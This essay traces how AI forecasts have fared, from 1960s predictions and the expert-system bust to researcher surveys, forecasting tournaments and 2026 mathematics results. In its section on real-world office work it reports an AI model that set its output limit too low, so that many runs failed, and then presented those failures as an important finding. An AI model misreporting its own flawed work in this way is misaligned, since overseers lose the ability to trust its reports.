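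- **Describing programs in human terms.** In 1976 McDermott had mocked researchers for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applied this to tests with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Programs had beaten human scores on them, sometimes by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.
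- **Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain.** If thinking depends on having a body and emotions, a computer as fast as a brain may still lack what it needs. This was an objection to everyone who had based a date on the brain's computing power, from Moravec onwards.

These arguments do not depend on what happened to expert systems in the 1980s. That history is most relevant to Mitchell's claim that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, suffered from brittleness "like all AI systems of the past". Both kinds of system were brittle, but for different reasons. An expert system failed because it lacked a rule, which someone had to write by hand, whereas a neural network failed because it had learned a misleading shortcut from its examples, which more varied examples could sometimes remove. The failure of expert systems therefore could not show how far engineers would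 get with neural networks. Mitchell noted that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

### Had people learned the lesson too well?

Other writers accepted the same record of failure but doubted that it justified so much scepticism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began *Superintelligence* (2014) with the old joke that human-level AI has been about twenty years away ever since the 1940s. He thought this showed that the pioneers had underestimated the technical difficulties, but not how great those difficulties were. But he also thought that the AI researchers who answered surveys gave too little probability to very late dates, partly because their field had such a poor record of predicting its own progress.

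Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to assess these forecasts, since it was deciding how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. Muehlhauser's study of old forecasts, published the same year, advised against drawing strong conclusions from their pattern. At least one large funder therefore found the forecasts credible enough to act on, even after examining the objection that AI had been overhyped before.

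Critics later argued that Open Philanthropy had still been too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when somebody could afford it. She defined such an AI as one that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20 to 30 percent a year. Her median date was 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the futurist mailing lists and co-founded a research institute on the dangers of AI, replied in 2021 that comparisons with the brain had never produced reliable dates.

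In 2025 Yudkowsky went further and accused the funder of letting this estimate determine its grants. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which a passenger in an expensive suit says there is a 10 percent chance it will sink within the week. Defenders replied that many of the funder's staff had expected AI sooner than 2050, and that most of its safety grants had been aimed at those earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo had put different numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of around 2030. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had made questionable forecasts himself, including a 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

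The dispute is hard to settle from public documents because people did not publish everything they believed. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which advisers close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that publicity would persuade others to build AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. If this was common, the published forecasts of those years make informed people look more sceptical than they were. The two sides argued about computing power and about who had influenced the grants, and said little about the AI winter.

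It is also missing from a candid reassessment by a former sceptic, the journalist Dylan Matthews. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, and found them preoccupied with AI. He worried in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting them from helping poor people and animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

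Matthews gave two reasons for the mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and required several leaps of imagination. He now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he has joined the side he once criticised, but he does not accept all its members' predictions and still doubts that the economy will soon grow by 30 percent a year.

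### Which failures made people sceptical?

The 1980s bust did the most damage to the name "artificial intelligence" and to careers. It explains the advice Mitchell received in 1990, and it was still affecting researchers two decades later. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, when Michael Wooldridge, the chair of the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers, few were interested. This was partly because they already had their own conferences.

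However, the failed forecasts that sceptics quoted were mostly from the 1960s or a little earlier. Mitchell's four examples of early overconfidence about machine intelligence date from 1958 to 1967. For the 1980s, she listed disappointing projects but quoted no predictions of human-level AI, which few people made in that decade. AI also had a doubtful reputation before anyone sold an expert system. McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability" (quoted in Muehlhauser).

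Even in the 1960s, researchers were less uniformly optimistic than the quotations suggest. One of Mitchell's four examples is the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1961 confidently expected something like a science fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. But Shannon also raised a technical doubt at a panel discussion that year, before there was any history of failure to learn from. He said that existing computers worked very differently from brains, and that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new type of machine.

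Technical doubts of this kind probably account for most of the scepticism among AI researchers between 1990 and 2022. The best evidence is Selman's account of how many researchers changed their minds between 2009 and about 2014 because computers had begun to recognise what was in a picture. If memories of the 1980s had been the main cause of their scepticism, one good result in computer vision should not have persuaded them so quickly.

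The bust may have had more influence on people outside the field, though mostly indirectly. Matthews did not cite the bust, but he took the silence of mainstream computer scientists as a sign that there was nothing to worry about. Some of them were quiet because they saw no prospect of human-level AI, and others because they had started their careers when using the words "artificial intelligence" could lose them a job. Outsiders could not tell the two groups apart.

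## How accurate AI forecasts have been: collections, surveys and tournaments

Early forecasts of human-level AI were mostly too optimistic, but since about 2019 forecasters have more often underestimated what AI would be able to do. Evidence about the accuracy of forecasts comes from collections of old predictions, repeated surveys of AI researchers, and forecasting tournaments whose questions have answers within a few years. These are better evidence than the handful of famous quotations that many sceptics used to support their assumption that AI forecasts are always too optimistic. People remember those quotations because they turned out badly, so they are a poor sample.

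### Collections of published predictions

Researchers at the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded gathered 257 AI predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala analysed in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 percent. A few people had predicted something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, and he left their dates unchanged.

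Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives little support to the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age. There was more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

If people keep saying "twenty years" for half a century, most of them must be wrong, but almost two thirds of the predictions named some other interval. The latest forecasts in the 16-to-25-year cluster also have not yet failed, because 16 to 25 years from 2012 is 2028 to 2037.

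Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had looked much like the rest when they were made, so they thought recent forecasts might have the same biases. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it named a date before 2012. A 1965 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not be among the failures.

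Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of other people. It came from a mistake with a spreadsheet, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed and both of them accepted. They had apparently read a column headed "expert authority" as a record of who was an expert. It actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert judgment instead of a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec therefore each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the kind of person who made them:

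| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the group that had chosen to work on human-level AI seems to have expected it soonest. This fits the view of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that predictions are biased because optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts also thinks that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

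Muehlhauser's 2016 study shows how much the collection depends on who compiled it. Muehlhauser used an edited version with 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 19 from everybody else. (Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the last group, but the groups would then add up to 75.) So almost two thirds of the forecasts came from one social circle or one series of interviews. Most of the interviews had appeared on a website that Yudkowsky's institute created, where its researchers could easily find them.

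Only three of the 65 forecasts date from between 1971 and 1992, a period that includes the whole expert system boom. This is probably both because AI researchers had stopped giving dates, having become cautious by the mid-1970s, and because the searchers looked in the wrong places. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collection had missed and suspected there were many more. The collection therefore can't show what typical AI researchers of the 1980s believed.

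Some of the individual entries are doubtful too. The original database includes Brad Darrach, a journalist whose 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher Darrach had interviewed complained of imaginary quotations. The database also counts some people more than once. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach and then pass human ability in about 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

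These collections show that several famous pioneers were badly wrong, but they can't establish how often AI forecasters in general are wrong, because nobody knows how many people held a view without publishing it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not discuss the speed of progress.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reduce this problem by also asking people who would not have volunteered a date. In 1973 the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Computers with adult human intelligence were expected within 20 years by 27 percent and in 20 to 50 years by 32 percent, while 42 percent thought they would take more than 50 years.

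Everyone in the first group was wrong, and so was the second group unless one thinks that human-level AI existed by 2022. The largest group was right, which makes the poll's record much better than quotations from the same period suggest. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used apparently recorded the whole poll of 67 people as a single prediction, with the same weight as one journalist's.

Muehlhauser found no other expert survey on the question until 2005. The longest series of surveys with consistent wording began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. Each person gave three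 estimates, such as the years by which the chance would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

A separate group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares all three published surveys, and the table gives the results of each.

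| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The middle date for all tasks barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. AI Impacts, which runs the series, also held a survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

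The exact dates deserve little trust. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet respondents' dates for the two are about 70 years apart. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, the median date was 17 years away when people had to name a year for each probability, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability for each year. That gap is larger than the well-known shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

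In the 2016 survey's narrower forecasts, researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models could translate fluently between major languages and write good school essays before those dates, so the forecasts were about right or slightly late. Researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, writing a bestselling book by 2049, and performing surgery by 2053.

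Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 narrow tasks and found that the predicted dates for 15 of them were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 survey. So researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner but many of the steps towards it later, and it is hard to see how both changes could be right.

The newest large set of expert forecasts comes from a panel surveyed every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened before 2100, the median expert expected it in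 2050. After including the 20 percent chance that it would not, the date by which AGI is more likely than not moves to the late 2050s.

AI nearly reached one of the same survey's forecasts before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete in 80 percent of attempts, based on how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The record had risen by more than four fifths of the predicted gain in under three weeks. Some experts may have answered after the announcement, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

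### Tournaments with checkable answers

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer precise questions, and the organisers score them when the answers are known. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single prediction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

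Forecasters on Metaculus assign probabilities to a range of values instead of giving a single number, so we can test for bias by checking where the true values fall in each forecast distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased, about half of the true values should be above the median and about a tenth should be in the top tenth of the distribution. If the true values are repeatedly near the top, the forecasts have been too low.

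Prieto found no bias across all 69 questions taken together, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that result was consistent with no bias.

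Prieto doubted whether some of the other questions measured AI's influence at all, so the results may not show that AI's abilities were growing faster than its influence. Several questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the counts of papers partly depended on when conferences took place. The forecasts were also not very good. About 70 percent did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible values. On Metaculus's usual scale, where an even spread scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions on all subjects.

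The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. They forecast separately, then spent months trying to change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, although the organisers paid them to share their best arguments.

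The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
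| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results were not independent, since better language models caused all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise for the forecasters than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about one in 500.

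The same forecasters were much too pessimistic about AI but, in the same year, much too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. On average, the specialists expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

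### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters made smaller errors when they were looking only a year ahead and had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's survey forecasts for the end of 2025. Most participants with AI experience were fairly junior, and half of all participants expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030. As a group, they therefore expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

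| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
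| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend there, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing a high score that might suggest their models were dangerous.

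The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had already passed the median of the earlier forecasts by the end of 2024, a year early. People who answered after the announcement overreacted, and their median was about ten points too high.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents mentioned would have led to a forecast of at most $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. This contradicts the pattern suggested by the Metaculus results, because an economic measure exceeded the forecasts by more than any benchmark did.

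Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges did contain it, so people's confidence was about right. For revenue, only 58 percent did. Participants knew less about AI's effects than about its test scores, and they made their revenue ranges too narrow to account for this.

### Mathematics

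Mathematics allows the clearest comparison between periods, because people have made forecasts about AI in mathematics since the 1950s and a proof is either correct or not. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years was decades too early.

Sixty years later, forecasters made the opposite mistake. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts made in the late 2010s by groups of fewer than 20 machine learning researchers. The median forecasts gave AI an even chance of doing well in the Putnam competition, a contest for the best young mathematicians, within 35 years, and of proving theorems good enough for top journals within 50 years, or by the late 2060s. Individual answers for the Putnam ranged from five years to a thousand.

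In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder task to its survey, in which a machine is given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one without further human help. Respondents seem to have expected this later than high-level machine intelligence, and so after 2047. That ordering makes little sense, because high-level machine intelligence would do every task better than people, including mathematics.

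Experts quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave AI an even chance of scoring 55 percent on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. This is very close to the test AI Impacts had described, and it came more than twenty years earlier than the respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected. The model made no reported progress on about 90% of the problems, but the test required only one solution.

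A month later, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Because they were involved, the proof may not count as solving a problem without human help. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that depends on a new idea. They thought the problem's age suggested that a proof was not close, but that any estimate would need very wide error bars. Most later forecasts about mathematics would have been better with wider error bars.

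### Why accurate short forecasts do not settle the long ones

AI forecasts from Simon's onward have erred in both directions, so adding twenty years to every forecast would not correct them. In the 1950s and 1960s, the best-known forecasters expected far too much of AI. Forecasts made between about 2016 and 2022 often underestimated its progress on tests and in mathematics, while one-year forecasts for 2025 were mostly close on tests but too low on revenue. Even within a single tournament, the direction of the error depended on the type of question.

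The two tournaments that allow a check suggest that knowing who forecasts the near future best doesn't help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. In the survey on 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

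One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. In an example from Epoch AI, the forecaster Eli Lifland expected AGI in the early 2030s, while another forecaster, Ege Erdil, expected it to take decades. They differed largely because Erdil thought benchmarks were a weaker measure of progress towards AGI, and next year's scores can't resolve that disagreement.

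RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, and by the end of 2025 a model had passed the human reference score. But its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves enormous programs and many jobs at once. An AI with a high score might therefore speed up research greatly or only slightly. Similarly, when DARPA's land vehicle met a target on one road, its engineers could not tell how it would do on the next.

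Benchmarks are also unusually easy to forecast, because they change often enough to show a trend that forecasters can extend. In the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule of projecting every trend forward. Transformative AI would break economic trends that have lasted for generations, so skill at extending trends does little to help forecasters judge when it will come.

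Long-range forecasts are hard to score even after many years. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only if its date was too early, so all the failed forecasts will be too optimistic, whatever the other forecasters believed. The same seemed true of forecasts about AI in mathematics until AI began to solve open problems, which showed how many people had given dates that were too late.

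Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to score. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the more likely outcome under a 10 percent forecast. Hundreds of such forecasts would give a forecaster a track record, but human-level AI will arrive at most once. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts develop good judgment when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, which nobody forecasting human-level AI has been able to do. Their spreadsheet error does not affect this argument.

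Judges may also disagree about whether a forecast has come true. The 2026 panel will settle its AGI question by a vote of its members. The panel also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 and another 35 percent to the levels above it. These figures are a direct forecast of something like transformative AI, but in 2040 people could agree on the facts and still choose different levels.

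The next large group of questions from the Persuasion Tournament is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. Both groups thought this was unlikely, so both will have been badly wrong if he has, and the result will barely distinguish between them if he hasn't.

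## Whether the 1980s are a sound guide to claims made today

Nobody can score most long-range AI forecasts yet, so people often judge them by comparing today's boom with earlier ones. The argument from the 1980s runs like this:

1. In the 1980s, people made bold claims about AI.
2. Those claims failed.
3. Today's boom resembles that one.
4. Today's claims therefore deserve less belief than they would otherwise get.

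The claims of the 1980s were bold, but few gave a date for human-level AI. Leading researchers now make much stronger claims. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These forecasts are closer to Herbert Simon's predictions of 1957 than to anything the sellers of expert systems promised.

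Most of the 1980s claims had not come true by their predicted dates, although researchers later reached several of the goals by other methods. This record is a good reason to doubt forecasters' dates and their faith in the fashionable method, but a weaker reason to think a goal is out of reach.

Some critics rely on a longer history. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and remarked that the book had previewed nearly all of today's claims. The subtitle's joke fits Kurzweil badly, because he predicted human-level AI by a fixed date, 2029, which was 24 years away when Quiggin reviewed the book and is three years away now.

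### How alike are the two booms?

Senator, whose 2026 paper compares the expert system boom with the boom in large language models, finds that one method again dominates the field. Only one paper title at AAAI's 2022 conference mentioned large language models, but 264 did in 2025. Both booms needed specialised hardware, and in both many projects disappointed the companies that paid for them. Senator cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. That figure is hard to compare with Gill's survey, which found about a third of expert systems still thriving, because most of the systems Gill traced had probably got past the pilot stage.

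Senator also describes large differences. Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. That is nearly ninety times as much after inflation, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending. In hardware, Lisp machines lost to workstations with a much larger market, whereas today's specialised chips have the mass market and some of the world's richest companies make them.

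The paper deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason or will lead to human-level AI. This avoids a heated dispute, but how the boom ends depends heavily on the answers. Senator wrote the paper soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, when many people were disappointed with that model, and before the main results of 2026.

Thomas Haigh made a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025. In both periods people hyped AI, needed the fastest computers for it, and applied the name to an arbitrary collection of technologies. But AI has gone from being mostly academic and funded by governments to mostly commercial and funded by investors. Haigh, who studied computer science in the early 1990s, remembers that the database techniques in his courses were simplified versions of methods that worked on real problems, whereas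 the AI techniques would have failed in serious use. By the 2020s, large technology companies were using AI throughout their products.

Haigh still doubted that chatbots could reason, and tested ChatGPT on a famous puzzle. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door now doubles the contestant's chance of winning. ChatGPT explained this well. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help. In one, the host opened a door to reveal the car. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six.

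This brittleness was much like an expert system's, and Haigh concluded that a technology so good at faking intelligence was unlikely to be the best basis for real intelligence. Less than two years later, language models were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Haigh had tested his program fairly, but the results were a poor guide to what its successors could do.

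The table compares the two booms on the points that matter most for forecasts.

| | 1980s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules that people wrote by hand | Patterns that models learn from text and other data |
| Range | One narrow problem per system | One model for writing, programming, mathematics and translation |
| Revenue | About $105 million for American expert system tool vendors in 1989 | A yearly rate of $30.4 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 |
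| Use | Several thousand systems, most of them small | 1.2 billion people a week using OpenAI's products in September 2026 |
| Measured progress | Little, outside speech recognition | Many benchmarks, and records of how well models predict text |
| Upkeep | Each customer revised its own rules | Developers retrain a shared model, and customers check its work |
| Main foreign rival, seen from the United States | Japan | China |

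The most important change is in how machines get their knowledge. An expert system improved only when someone wrote another rule, whereas a language model can improve in many subjects at once when its developers add data and computing power. But as Senator notes, nobody has checked all of this learned knowledge for accuracy, and people can hardly examine it because it is spread across an enormous number of numerical settings. When DEC's expert system left out a cable, an engineer could find the rule responsible.

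Upkeep now costs each customer less because one developer maintains a model for all of them, and sharing the expense makes very high costs bearable. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, far more than DEC could have spent on XCON. Customers still have some upkeep to do themselves. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote in 2026 that AI was producing nearly all the code at many companies, and that people were still discovering how this affected code quality, long-term maintenance and programmer burnout.

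Adjusted for inflation, the three AI companies' revenue was more than a hundred times that of the 1989 tool vendors. This makes it hard to argue that customers will soon discover that the products are useless, but it does not show that investors will get their money back or that human-level AI is close.

State rivalry is the closest parallel with the 1980s. In 2018 Garvey saw promises about AI turning into threats again, with China in Japan's place. Garvey thought this threat might have more substance than Japan's, because a Chinese government plan aimed at world dominance in AI by 2030. Frightening claims can also serve as advertising. Haigh calls a 2023 statement "critihype", in which hundreds of experts warned that AI might cause human extinction. Rivalry and alarm help explain why AI keeps attracting money, but they are poor evidence for or against claims about the technology, because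 a warning that works as publicity can still be true.

### Measured progress and real work

In November 2026 OpenAI published a running record of progress on a single scale, which the promoters of expert systems never had. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. Researchers measure perplexity by showing a model text it has not seen before and recording how much probability it assigns to each piece of text that comes next. The higher these probabilities, the lower the perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

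GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

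It is unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user offered a mundane explanation for the acceleration: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and when it solved the problem, the delayed improvements arrived together. If so, much of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. Broader indices of AI capability also show no matching jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

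Perplexity also leaves out a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures and pointed out that they do not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The data are therefore better evidence against a stall than for a lasting acceleration. Raschka (2026) observed in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they show pre-training was still improving.

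Mathematics provides evidence that does not rely on the companies' own scales. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Nobody can prepare a model for an unsolved problem the way DARPA's contractors prepared their vehicle for a particular road. But mathematicians can state such a problem exactly and check the answer, which is rarely possible in most jobs.

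Models do less well at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a person's work. The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, so every piece of work still needed correcting. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

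A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although the best averaged 82 percent. This result depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses tasks. It had already removed one, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always make models look unready.

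A large improvement in one task can lead to a much smaller improvement in the final product, as programming shows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Expert systems for medical diagnosis also improved one task without a matching improvement in the final result. Still, a 30 percent increase in releases is a substantial gain from a technology that few programmers used five years earlier.

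### Fast forecasts and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue from history, but they compare AI with electricity and the internet rather than with earlier AI booms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the slower process in which its use spreads through the economy while organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

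In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. They do not expect AI to stop improving, so they thought it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters. One of their examples of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

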